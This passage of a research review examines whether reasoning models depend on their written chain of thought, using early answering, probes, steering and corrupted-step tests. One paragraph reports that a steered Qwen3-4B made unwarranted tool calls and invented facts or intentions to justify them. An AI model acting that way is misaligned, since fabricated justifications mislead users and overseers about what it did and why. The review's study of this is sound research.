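Here p₀ is the confidence without reasoning and pₙ is the confidence after all of the reasoning. If p₀ is 0.1, pₙ is 0.9 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. On ZebraLogic, intermediate guesses were more common than sentences with no guess, even at α = 0.7, the strictest setting. On AIME, GPT-OSS 20B made very few intermediate guesses, while the other two models made more.

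If each guess is a candidate that the model tries and drops, responses with more guesses should be longer. For GPT-OSS 20B on MATH-500, the median length rose from 252 tokens with no guesses to 893 with four or more. On ZebraLogic, it rose from 1,573 tokens with one or two guesses to 5,910 with more than three. On AIME, length and number of guesses were not significantly related. But a longer response can also be cut at more points, which creates more chances for a stray answer.

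The threshold lowers the share of GPT-OSS 20B's MATH-500 responses that contain at least one intermediate guess from 89% to 41%. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, looked only at answers written out in the models' reasoning. For each of eight models, including GPT-OSS 20B, they had a language model mark these answers in 3,427 responses to problems from five mathematics benchmarks. More than 90% of the later answers repeated the previous answer or, like it, were correct, and for most models less than 2% corrected a mistake.

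Many of the guesses on mathematics problems are therefore probably answers the model produces when forced to respond, not solutions it had already proposed. The search explanation fits logic puzzles better, since a solver often has to assume that someone lives in a particular house and follow the consequences until they lead to a contradiction.

### Choosing a move in a grid

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, gave GPT-OSS 20B a maze-like task on a nine-by-nine grid, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. The model reasoned before every move. The researchers cut this reasoning off at many points and each time made the model choose left, right, up or down.

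The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, which happened at a median of 49% of the way through the text. The probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing, to 0.92 in the last quarter. In 753 decisions, the researchers identified a sentence in which the model committed to a move. The preference had nearly always settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens.

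Okcu and colleagues describe this as a gradual process, whereas Scalena and colleagues found sharp jumps in the same model. The average probabilities fit both accounts, because sharp jumps at different points in different responses also average out to a smooth curve. But six changes of preference suggest that a single jump doesn't fully explain the process on this task.

The written text strongly influenced the model's choice of move. When Okcu and colleagues paired one position with reasoning written for another, the model gave the other position's move a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had originally chosen. When they added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct, the preferred move switched in every case where the model was less than 70% confident in its eventual move, and in 62.5% of cases where it was at least 95% confident.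 A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

Changing the activations had much less effect. Steering towards a particular move worked 3.6% of the time, the same as steering in a random direction, which matches Cox and colleagues' result for this model. Replacing all the activations at one layer for the last twelve tokens of reasoning produced the intended move in at most 20.8% of cases. This is limited evidence against a decision stored in the activations, since the model could still attend to everything it had written before those twelve tokens.

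### Difficulty and model family

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the boundary's position depends mainly on the model family, not on task difficulty. Their results for Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS 20B don't overlap, so the models clearly differ. But the researchers dropped all responses to questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning. This makes sense for their purpose, because a model's confidence has little room to rise if it already has the answer, but it also removes the easy cases, where an effect of difficulty would be most visible.

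Suppose a model can directly answer 60% of an easy set of problems and 10% of a hard set, and reaches its other answers halfway through its text. If the filter removes the problems it can answer directly, the model reaches its answers an average of 50% of the way through the text in both sets. If those problems are kept and counted as 0%, the average is 20% for the easy set and 45% for the hard one.

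Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, kept the easy cases. They collected responses from four reasoning models to 60 school word problems from GSM8K and 150 problems from MATH-500, and analysed the 1,880 correct ones. They cut each response after every step, or at about 30 points in long responses, and recorded k*, the first step after which the early answer was correct. The share of the N steps that the model could have left out is

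ρ = 1 − k*/N.

MATH-500 grades its problems from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest). The table compares these two levels.

| Model | Removable share, level 1 → 5 | Steps needed, level 1 → 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% → 58.9% | 1.6 → 19.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.7% → 84.7% | 1.1 → 16.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.1% → 46.1% | 4.5 → 32.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.9% → 82.6% | 1.0 → 30.5 |

The choice of model matters more than difficulty when the measure is a share of the text. The models differ by 23 percentage points at level 1 and 39 at level 5, while each model's share changes by 10 to 27 points between those levels. Difficulty has the larger effect on the number of steps. Each model needs 7 to 30 times as many steps at level 5 as at level 1, while the highest step count at level 5 is only twice the lowest.

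The two measures disagree because the share also depends on how much a model writes after it can answer correctly. Across all MATH-500 problems, DeepSeek-R1 needs 7.7 steps on average and QwQ-32B needs 7.2. But R1 writes 21 steps and QwQ writes 46, so the removable shares are 69% and 91%. A similar difference in length could explain part of the gap between Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS 20B, since Scalena and colleagues also measure the boundary as a share of the text.

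Problems within the same benchmark also vary greatly in how many of the written steps are needed to reach the answer. Zhai and colleagues describe an algebra question about the domain of log x², on which R1 wrote 86 steps although the first was enough. On a question about converting a number to another base, it needed all 45 of its steps because each made a new substitution in the calculation. On a question about seating people in a circle, it wrote 141 steps, but the first set out the method, which was enough to recover the answer.

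A model that can answer after its first reasoning step may not be using that step. The shortest reasoning Zhai and colleagues tested was one step, so their results can't distinguish answers that need the first step from answers that need no reasoning. When they had GPT-4o-mini answer from the same partial reasoning in place of the original model, the share of reasoning that could be removed on MATH-500 fell from 91% to 31% for Qwen3 and from 69% to 58% for R1. They suggest that Qwen3 is particularly good at reading its own style of reasoning, but it may also be better than GPT-4o-mini at solving these problems directly.

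### Why the text continues

Zhai and colleagues blame the surplus text on training that rewards correct answers regardless of length. In their mathematical model, a problem needs K successful steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p. They present a theorem that, under this reward, no strategy with a finite average length is optimal.

This holds only if the model can't detect which attempts have succeeded. A model that can detect successes could stop after K of them, which would take K/p attempts on average and always solve the problem. The paper's own proof uses a strategy that continues until it has K successes. A weaker conclusion still holds: a reward that ignores length doesn't favor stopping early, and rechecking an uncertain answer can help.

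Kang and colleagues found that, depending on the model, 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens came after the first written answer and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

### Settling points on five benchmarks

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, measured where in its reasoning a model settles on an answer, again without removing questions that the model could answer directly. The table gives the most common settling point for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output, as a fraction of the sentences in its reasoning. The last two columns compare the model's normal accuracy with its accuracy when the researchers stopped it after it had given the same early answer several times in a row.

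| Benchmark | Settling point | Full reasoning | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | near 0 | 35.0% | 38.4% |
| GSM8K | about 0.8 | 89.4% | 87.6% |
| MATH-500 | about 0.8 | 91.0% | 55.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | near 0.9 | 33.3% | 14.1% |
| AIME 2024 | near 0.9 | 73.3% | 13.3% |

These results show a large difference between tasks for one model. The contrast between recall and calculation fits that difference better than difficulty, measured by accuracy, does. The model usually has its final answer almost immediately on Natural Questions, though it gets only 35% right, and settles much later on MATH-500, where it gets 91% right.

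The GPQA result is less reliable. The model's 33.3% is close to the 25% expected from guessing. The 14.1% is well below 25%, possibly because many responses lacked a usable answer.

Stopping early lowers accuracy, which shows that a model can repeat an answer and still change it later. On MATH-500 and AIME, the model often keeps a wrong answer for several sentences before replacing it. A method that treats a few matching early answers as proof that the model has finished can therefore stop it at a wrong answer.

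The studies also place the answer at different points because they measure different events. On MATH-500, Liu and Wang's 32-billion-parameter model most often settles on its answer about 80% of the way through its reasoning. Zhai and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the same kind of data, first produces the correct answer after about 39% on average. This is probably because an early answer is often correct for a while, changes, and then becomes correct again, which delays the settling point but not the first correct answer. The smaller model is unlikely to be solving the problems faster.

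Kang and colleagues measure where the first answer appears in the text. Averaged over their eight models, it comes later on AIME than on MATH-500. Their study and Liu and Wang's both find that answers form later on harder mathematics, even as a share of the text.

### Puzzles that are too hard

Difficulty can have the opposite effect when a model rarely finds a solution. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on easy and hard Countdown puzzles with a reward for correct answers. They then cut its reasoning at six evenly spaced points, from none of the text to all of it, and recorded the share of early answers that were correct at each point, c₁ to c₆. Their score for premature confidence is

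0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.1c₄ − 0.3c₅ − 0.5c₆.

A response scores −0.9 if it is right only in the second half and 0 if it is right from the start. Gai and colleagues interpret a score of 0 as a sign that the model fixed its answer before reasoning. The average score was −0.276 on the easy puzzles and −0.018 on the hard ones, so they conclude that the model commits to an answer earlier on hard puzzles.

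However, a response that is wrong at every point also scores 0, and the model solved only 19.1% of the hard puzzles, compared with 79.2% of the easy ones. If wrong responses contribute nothing, dividing each score by the accuracy roughly corrects for this, giving −0.35 for the easy puzzles and −0.09 for the hard ones. The few correct answers to hard puzzles therefore still seem to come early, perhaps because the model can find most of them without a written search.

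Gai and colleagues attribute this to what the model can already do when training starts. If it rarely writes a search that leads to the solution, the reward has little to reinforce. In some training runs, the model stopped reasoning and wrote only the final equation. When the researchers told one such version to write out its thinking, it solved 59% of 100 puzzles, while a version that had kept reasoning throughout training solved 98%.

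The researchers then changed the reward to favour answers that become correct gradually. Accuracy rose from 19.1% to 61.1% on the hard puzzles, but only from 79.2% to 81.4% on the easy ones. Part of the gain came from giving wrong responses credit for being right at some point. To remove that credit, the researchers applied the new reward only to correct responses, and accuracy on the hard puzzles still rose by 24 points. Different training taught the same model to make better use of its written steps, so its original early answers were not a fixed result of the puzzles' difficulty.

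## Code, tool choice and search queries

A model working as an agent often has to produce a search query, a tool call or a program rather than a number or an option letter. Datta and colleagues applied the same early-answering procedure to multiple-choice questions, numeric problems, search queries and tool choices. They tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 20B at medium and high reasoning effort.

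### Four kinds of answer

The table shows how often the early answer stayed the same from before the first sentence of reasoning to the end. Each range covers the four Qwen3 models and both settings of GPT-OSS 20B. In the smoothed figures, a new answer counts only after it has held for several steps.

| Answer | Task | Never changes | Never changes, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Choose one tool from a list | 87–99% | 96–100% |
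| Search query | Write a query to find the answer to a question | 53–88% | 63–100% |
| Option letter | MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, cut to four options | 50–68% | 59–73% |
| Number | Competition mathematics | 8–31% | 13–38% |

On average, the early answer to a numeric problem changed 7 to 14 times before smoothing, while search queries and tool choices changed less than once. The tools took no arguments, so the model only had to name one. Every numeric problem had a correct answer that fit in a single token.

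On Qwen3-4B, the text after the answer last changes makes up 36% of the reasoning on multiple-choice questions, 43% on numeric problems, 65% on search queries and 41% on tool choices. These averages evidently exclude answers that never change, since each of those would count as 100% and 98% of this model's tool choices never change. Including them raises the four shares to roughly 73%, 54%, 84% and 99%, respectively.

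In the paper's headline result, Qwen3-4B's answer changes on only 32% of items. Pooling the smoothed results for all 3,500 items gives about 31%, but 1,000 of those items are tool choices, and excluding them would raise the figure to 43%.

### What counts as a change

Smoothing removes stray answers, but it can also remove real changes. If a new answer has to hold for three steps, a change in the last two sentences never counts, even when it determines the final answer. This matters most when the reasoning is short. GPT-OSS 20B writes only about 60 tokens of reasoning at medium effort and 190 at high effort when it changes its query. At high effort, smoothing raises the share of queries counted as unchanged from 75% to 97%, so the unsmoothed figures are safer for search queries.

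Two queries can also mean the same thing in different words. Datta and colleagues therefore used a separate language model to turn each query into a list of numbers, and treated two queries as the same if the cosine of the angle between their lists was at least 0.9, which allows an angle of up to about 26 degrees. Small differences can add up without being counted as a change. If a query turns by 20 degrees after one sentence and by another 20 in the same direction after the next, each step has a similarity of 0.94 and counts as no change, but the first and last queries are 40 degrees apart and have a similarity of 0.77.

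The threshold is also close to typical similarity scores, so a slightly different one could change the share of stable queries considerably. When the researchers stopped the models almost immediately, the average similarity between the resulting queries and the final ones was 0.90 for Qwen3-4B and 0.93 for Qwen3-8B. The researchers did not run the searches, so a query that differs only in a name or a year might count as the same but return different documents.

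### Format, content and difficulty

The four formats also differ in subject. The numeric problems are all mathematics, while many MMLU-Pro questions depend on knowledge. When Qwen3-4B is stopped before it reasons, its accuracy falls by 15 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and by 60 on the numeric problems. The low stability of numeric answers may therefore come mostly from the subject rather than the answer format. Giving a model the same problems with and without answer options would separate the two explanations.

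Within the multiple-choice format, harder questions produce more changes. On GPQA-Diamond, which also has four options, only 36% of answers never changed. An unchanged answer can still be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, 39% of answers never changed but accuracy was 5%, so at least 34% of answers were wrong from start to finish. On AIME 2026, 27% of answers never changed and accuracy was 73%, which would fit a sample of only eleven problems (three unchanged, eight correct).

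The length of the reasoning also varies with the type of output. Qwen3-4B writes about 230 tokens before a search query, 1,280 before an option letter and 2,030 before a number. Longer reasoning has more points at which an early answer can differ from the final one.

Datta and colleagues also trained probes to detect when the answer had settled. On multiple-choice questions, using a probe to stop Qwen3-4B saved 483 tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, while stopping at random saved 513 tokens and lowered it by 4.5 points. On numeric problems, the probe saved 836 tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, while random stopping saved 952 tokens and lowered it by 21.8 points. A single probe trained on all four formats did about as well as the separate probes, so the signs that an answer has settled seem to be partly the same across formats.

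### Choosing a tool

Many tool choices may be stable because the request makes the right tool nearly explicit. A question about the weather in Tokyo calls for a weather tool, and the model can match the two without a chain of steps. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over two or three example requests for each tool, then matched new requests to the closest average. This predicted the right tool well, but so did a separate text-matching model given only the request. The activations may therefore mostly reflect the request's topic.

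To test whether activations also affect the choice of tool, the researchers added the difference between two tools' average activations to the activations at the last token of the prompt. With a list of 15 tools, this made eight models name the intended tool in 56–78% of pairs. The researchers steered only at that token, whereas Cox and colleagues steered throughout the response. However, the models named a tool straight away, so the experiment does not show whether the change would persist if they reasoned first.

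This set-up is open to Han and colleagues' objection about the next word, because the tool's name comes directly after the steered token. Wu and colleagues compared their steering with a simpler intervention that only made the tool's name more likely. In the last layer, the simpler intervention worked at least as well. In the middle layers of the three models they examined, steering changed the model's choice of tool more often than the simpler intervention did, so it affected something besides the likelihood of the name.

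Steering never switched the model's choice between tools as similar as "send_email" and "send_message". Requests that could fit either tool would better test whether reasoning can change the choice. Datta and colleagues do not report how similar their tools were.

An agent must also decide whether to use a tool at all. Esakkiraja and colleagues found that probes could predict this decision before the reasoning began, with an AUC above 0.9 for Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on both benchmarks. The probes did worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning and then recovered. Predictions made before the reasoning matched those made at its end more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may still change some decisions.

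One request was to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it could not play music. When the researchers steered it towards using a tool, it noted the mismatch, then set the volume to 100. Two language models sorted the steered responses by type. On one benchmark, they agreed on the type of 58 responses in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or intentions to justify the call.

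In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether it would fail a task without tools. The probes reached an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96. Yet Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which models can solve without them. A probe for whether a model needs a tool is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will call one.

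### Working out what a program prints

There is much less evidence on code, and most of it comes from small models and programs of a few lines. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) cites a review of 156 code benchmarks, 86 of which test writing code. Far fewer test whether a model can work out what existing code does.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, gave 16 models short Python programs and made them state the result without reasoning. This is a simplified version of one program:

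```
a, b = 3, 4
for i in range(4):
    a, b = b, a + 1
print(a)
```

On each pass, a takes the old value of b, and b becomes the old value of a plus one.

| After pass | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |

The program prints 5. Each row depends on the one before, so following the code literally takes four successive steps. But every two passes add one to both numbers, so a model that detects this pattern can add 2 to 3 and skip the intermediate rows. The number of passes is therefore only an upper limit on the serial depth. Making the loop branch on the current value of `a` would usually remove the shortcut.

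A program counted as resolved if the final answer was correct and two tests both found that answer in the activations at the same layer. One test was a linear probe. The other copied the activations into a prompt without the code and let the model's remaining layers produce a digit. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of programs resolved fell from 43% to 13% as the number of arithmetic steps rose from two to four, and from 61% to 2.5% as the number of nested function calls rose from one to three.

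These shares understate accuracy, because a model can answer correctly without passing both tests. With those answers included, accuracy is about 42% on loops and about 34% on the same calculations with every pass written out as a separate line. The two versions have the same serial depth, so the way a program is written also affects whether the model can work out the result directly.

*CRUXEval* (2024) compared models' answers with and without written reasoning on short Python functions. Reasoning helped GPT-4 and Code Llama 34B predict both a function's output from its input and a possible input from its output. It helped GPT-3.5 only with outputs, and Code Llama 13B with neither. Gains were larger for outputs, which a model can find by following the code line by line. For every model except GPT-4, reasoning also made many answers wrong. Chen and colleagues did not test written reasoning,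 but they found that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's direct answers were right on 50.5% of 200 functions from the same benchmark, so written steps are not always necessary.

Some questions about code can be answered without tracing how it runs. *CodeMMLU* (2024) found that asking models to reason lowered their scores on questions about programming knowledge, similar to the results on other recall questions.

### Reading a program's values from activations

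Chen and colleagues' best probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B found the right result for 72% of the programs with nested function calls, although the model got only about 30% right. The activations may contain answers the model fails to use. But the probe's training programs came from the same templates and had the same ten possible answers, so it may also have learned to work out some results from numbers in the code. Kudo and colleagues' first probes on equation chains seem to have had a similar problem.

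A stricter comparison supports this concern. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed four code models for the final value of a variable in real Python programs. The probes did about three times as well as guessing from the full list of possible values, but no better than picking at random from the values visible in the prompt, which is right about 31% of the time. The models themselves were right 70–75% of the time, so the probes failed to recover many of the values the models could work out.

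Results from small models trained on programs are also mixed. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) used probes to recover a program's intermediate states while a model wrote it. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) studied a model trained to follow chains of variable assignments, but the best probe recovered only 31% of variable values and 9% of complete program states. The model may look up each value when it needs it instead of storing the whole state after every line, in which case a probe at the end of a line would find little.

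### Early answering on whole programs

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, tested rules for cutting reasoning short on several kinds of task, including LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems where a program must pass every test. The table compares accuracy without reasoning and with full reasoning.

| Model | Mathematics and science | Writing programs |
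|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29.7% → 59.0% | 27.8% → 41.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 38.1% → 82.4% | 38.5% → 51.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.9% → 80.2% | 25.4% → 42.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.3% → 82.1% | 35.6% → 53.0% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 29.7% → 74.9% | 19.1% → 38.2% |

Reasoning adds 13 to 19 points on programming and 29 to 45 on mathematics and science. A program is itself a written sequence of steps, so the smaller gain on programming does not mean that programming requires fewer of them. The average solution is about 600 tokens long, and a model that skips its reasoning can still build every line on the lines above it, put intermediate results into named variables, and plan in comments.

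The length of programs also makes early answers hard to interpret. The first token of a multiple-choice answer is the whole answer, but in the solutions that Nguyen and colleagues print, the first 20 tokens only import standard libraries and declare a function. Those tokens would look much the same whatever method the model went on to use, so high confidence in them is weak evidence that the model has found a solution. The researchers therefore applied the stopping rules to five times as much of each early answer on programming problems.

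EntroCut, a rule that cuts reasoning short based on the model's uncertainty, reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on programming from 53.0% to 38.5%, only three points above its accuracy without reasoning. On mathematics and science, the same rule kept about three-quarters of the gain from reasoning. The model may need more of its reasoning to write programs, or the rule may be responding to the model's confidence about a standard opening rather than about the solution.

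Researchers also need a way to tell whether two early programs are the same answer. Programs that return "n % 2 == 0" and "not n & 1" both test whether a whole number n is even, and they always give the same result despite their different text. But changing a single "<" to "<=" can make a correct program fail. Some stopping rules wait until successive early answers agree. Nguyen and colleagues left these rules out of the programming tests because each comparison would require a complete program.

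A probe can predict whether a model's eventual program will pass its tests without writing the program itself. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) did this from the prompt alone. However, prompt length by itself predicted success better than chance, and a model can be likely to solve an easy problem before it has worked out any of the solution.

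Running early programs on a fixed set of inputs and comparing their outputs would solve the matching problem, but cutting one response at 30 points and writing a 600-token program each time would take 18,000 tokens. It would still be unclear how much of each program the model had worked out before the cut and how much while writing the code.

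## Corrupting one written step

A corrupted-step test inserts a mistake into a model's reasoning instead of cutting the reasoning short, as early answering does. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran this test on thousands of questions and concluded that models follow their written steps on hard tasks and mostly ignore them on easy ones.

### Three ways to continue

Jia and Mu tested Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks that includes ordering objects, judging arguments and evaluating long sums. They kept the 7,691 questions that the model answered correctly in at least three written steps. Then they altered one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model continue.

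In one word problem, a girl has 5 apples and buys 3 more. In the altered step, she buys 7 and has 12. If the model then writes that she has 8 apples, Jia and Mu call this silent bypass. If it writes that the number in the problem is 3, not 7, they call this self-correction. If it writes that she now has 12 apples, the error has propagated.

On GSM8K, the researchers changed numbers or arithmetic signs. On the other two benchmarks, they changed the argument, for example by confidently asserting a wrong option or ruling out the right one.

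| Measure | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| Error propagation | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Self-correction | 1.6% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| Silent bypass | 94.5% | 41.5% | 37.4% |

The split between bypass and self-correction is unreliable. A language model sorted the continuations that ended in the right answer, and rewording its instructions changed the share it labelled as bypass from 4.0% to 89.2%. Some responses also fit neither label well. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash received a solution with an arithmetic error, proposed to check it for mistakes and reached the right answer without naming the error. Error propagation is a steadier measure because it requires a wrong final answer.

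### Checking the labels by hand

Two people labelled 500 of the continuations and always agreed on which ones had propagated an error, but on BBH they often disagreed with the automatic scoring program. Of 35 BBH continuations that the program had marked as propagating an error, 14 had the right answer. In most of these cases, the program had misread a stray letter "A" as the model's choice.

If the same share of all BBH errors were false, the rate would fall from 40.9% to about 25%, close to MMLU's 22.3%. In a random sample, the annotators found propagated errors in 6 of 25 continuations from BBH, 4 of 27 from MMLU and none of 8 from GSM8K. The benchmarks rank in the same order, but the sample is too small to show that BBH and MMLU differ.

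These scoring mistakes occur on subtasks whose answers are words or option letters. Some of these subtasks have the highest rates, such as formal fallacies (87.1%) and sports (85.1%). In Cox and colleagues' experiments on similar sports questions, misleading reasoning changed at most 54% of any model's answers.

The comparison within MMLU is better evidence. All its questions have four options, the researchers altered them in the same ways, and the annotators found no such scoring mistakes. Across 29 subjects, error propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, and it generally rose as accuracy fell:

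| MMLU subject | Accuracy | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|
| High-school psychology | 93% | 7.5% |
| High-school biology | 88% | 13.9% |
| Anatomy | 70% | 25.0% |
| Formal logic | 48% | 40.7% |
| College mathematics | 36% | 52.2% |

Lucky guesses could account for part of this trend. Suppose the model knows some of the answers in college mathematics and guesses the rest at random. To score 36% with four options, it would have to know about 15% of the answers and guess another 21% correctly, so about 59% of its correct answers would be luck. If any change to the text made it guess again, three-quarters of those lucky answers would become wrong. That would produce an error rate of 44%, even if the model never followed the altered step. In psychology, the same calculation gives 2%.

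Jia and Mu checked whether continuations with wrong answers reuse words that appear only in the altered step. On MMLU, 3.8% of those words reappeared when the error propagated and 1.9% when the model bypassed it. The altered step therefore has some influence, but the figures don't show how many of the wrong answers it caused. Rewording a step without adding a mistake would show how many answers change anyway.

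### What the 98.8% measures

The study's headline result is that task difficulty accounts for 98.8% of explained deviance, and the kind of alteration for 0.8%. Deviance measures how poorly a statistical model predicts a set of outcomes:

D = −2 × the sum of log(probability given to what actually happened).

Jia and Mu fitted a regression to 28,584 continuations, including 7,346 from extra experiments that altered text on GSM8K and numbers on harder tasks. Adding the kind of alteration (numbers or text) to the regression lowered the deviance by 29.4. Adding difficulty next lowered it by another 3,567.0, and adding their interaction lowered it by 13.8. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the total reduction in deviance.

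This is a share of the deviance that the regression explains. The published error rates imply a starting deviance of roughly 32,000, and the regression as a whole explains only about 11% of it. Most of the uncertainty about whether an error will propagate therefore remains even when a question's difficulty level is known.

The regression also uses a ranking of difficulty rather than a direct measure. The ranking has four groups, from easiest to hardest: GSM8K, MMLU, most of BBH, and BBH's multistep arithmetic, which consists of long sums with brackets. Jia and Mu don't give Gemma's accuracy on the arithmetic subtask, but the number of continuations suggests that it is one of the easier subtasks. The text alterations produced 612 continuations. At about three per question, the usual number in this study, Gemma must have solved about 204 of the subtask's 250 questions, or 82%, which is far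 above its BBH average and not much below its accuracy on GSM8K.

The kind of alteration matters a great deal on this subtask:

| What the researchers altered | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers or signs | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Altering numbers instead of text raises the error rate by 46 percentage points on multistep arithmetic but lowers it by 4 points on true-or-false expressions and 8 points on counting objects. These effects partly cancel in an overall average, so the kind of alteration looks unimportant. Jia and Mu also say the regression's top group contains only numerical alterations. The regression therefore attributes a high error rate to difficulty, although on multistep arithmetic that rate depends on altering numbers.

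Difficulty's share is still 97.1% when multistep arithmetic is merged with the rest of BBH, so the headline result doesn't depend on putting multistep arithmetic in its own top group. But after the merge, "difficulty" only means which benchmark a question comes from, and the benchmarks also differ in subject, format and scoring mistakes.

When the researchers only added 1 to a number, errors propagated in 6.1% of cases on GSM8K and 68.1% on multistep arithmetic. Accuracy can't explain this gap, because Gemma solves most of the questions in both tasks. The gap may exist because the model can correct an error more easily when the question contains the right number. In the apple problem, the altered 7 contradicts the question, and the model can copy the 3 from there. An intermediate result in a long sum doesn't appear in the question, so the model would have to repeat earlier calculations to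 correct it.

### Other models

Jia and Mu repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Each cell gives the original accuracy, then the rate of error propagation.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5%, 3.9% | 74.8%, 22.3% | 57.9%, 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3%, 12.4% | 40.8%, 62.8% | 40.1%, 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.5%, 5.1% | 52.4%, 2.7% | 20.2%, 16.8% |

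Llama shows the same order as Gemma and has a higher error rate on every benchmark, as expected if errors propagate more when a task is hard for the model. On multistep arithmetic, numerical errors propagated about 78% of the time. But Llama's error rate on GSM8K is lower than Gemma's on MMLU, even though GSM8K is harder for Llama than MMLU is for Gemma. If only difficulty for the model mattered, Llama's rate would be higher, so the kind of task, or the kind of alteration that suits it, must also matter.

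The distilled model rarely propagates errors, and its propagation rates do not follow accuracy. Jia and Mu suggest that its training taught it to check its own work. Another possible explanation is that the model copied the answer from its earlier reasoning, if that reasoning was still in the prompt. The model reasons at length, usually reaching an answer, before it writes up a solution in numbered steps, and Jia and Mu altered the numbered steps.

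Jia and Mu also tried to change the outcome by steering Gemma. A probe on the activations around the altered step predicted silent bypass with 79.4% accuracy, compared with about 67% for always guessing the more common label. But steering along a single probe direction had no more effect than steering in a random direction. Steering along eight directions at once changed the outcome for 14 of 57 propagated errors.

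### Working the answer out again

Jia and Mu describe the written reasoning on easy tasks as decoration, because the model reaches the right answer regardless of what the altered step contains. They also argue that the model can't derive the answer again if it has to continue the same text instead of answering in a new turn. But the question is still in the prompt and the model can write more steps, so it can redo the calculation.

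In an invented problem, four boxes hold six eggs each, and five of the eggs break. The model's first step is 4 × 6 = 24, and the answer is 19 unbroken eggs. The table shows how one model could respond to three tests.

| Test | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Answer before any reasoning | 20 |
| Change 24 to 28, then answer at once | 23 |
| Change 24 to 28, then continue writing | Four sixes are 24, and 24 − 5 = 19. |

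The first response is wrong because this model can't get the answer without writing something. The second is wrong because it uses the altered number. The third is right, and Jia and Mu would count it as a bypass or a self-correction, even though the model had no answer until it wrote the new calculation. This can explain why GSM8K looks almost independent of written reasoning in their test, while in Liu and Wang's test on the same benchmark, early answers usually stopped changing only about 80% of the way through the reasoning.

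Recovery often takes a lot of extra text. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, false facts, random characters and unrelated text into the reasoning of nine open reasoning models. The models were working on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve, and each altered chain was continued eight times. The models usually recovered, but irrelevant or misleading insertions could increase the length of the reasoning by more than 200%. A model that had already settled on an answer would not need so much text to reach it, though it might write some of that text to check itself.

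*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) uses nearly the same procedure on GSM8K and MATH-500. It moves decimal points or swaps operators in the first 100 tokens of a solution. It treats recovery as a skill and does not suggest that the model was ignoring its text.

Errors do more damage near the start of the reasoning. In Jia and Mu's test, 33.5% of errors propagated when the altered step came a quarter of the way through, compared with 22.5% at three-quarters. Von Recum and colleagues found the same trend, and *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that a slightly wrong first step substantially lowered reasoning models' accuracy. An early error can misdirect the whole solution, while a late one leaves more correct text for the model to use, as in Scalena and colleagues' experiments with altered numbers.

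### How an altered number changes what the model reads

A model may rely on a written number only as long as nothing contradicts it. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, studied this in GPT-OSS 20B with sums of two three-digit numbers. They chose the task because the model can often do it without reasoning, so it may or may not use the steps it writes. They put the reasoning for 256 sums into one fixed format. For 111 + 435, it runs:

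111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. So the sum is 546.

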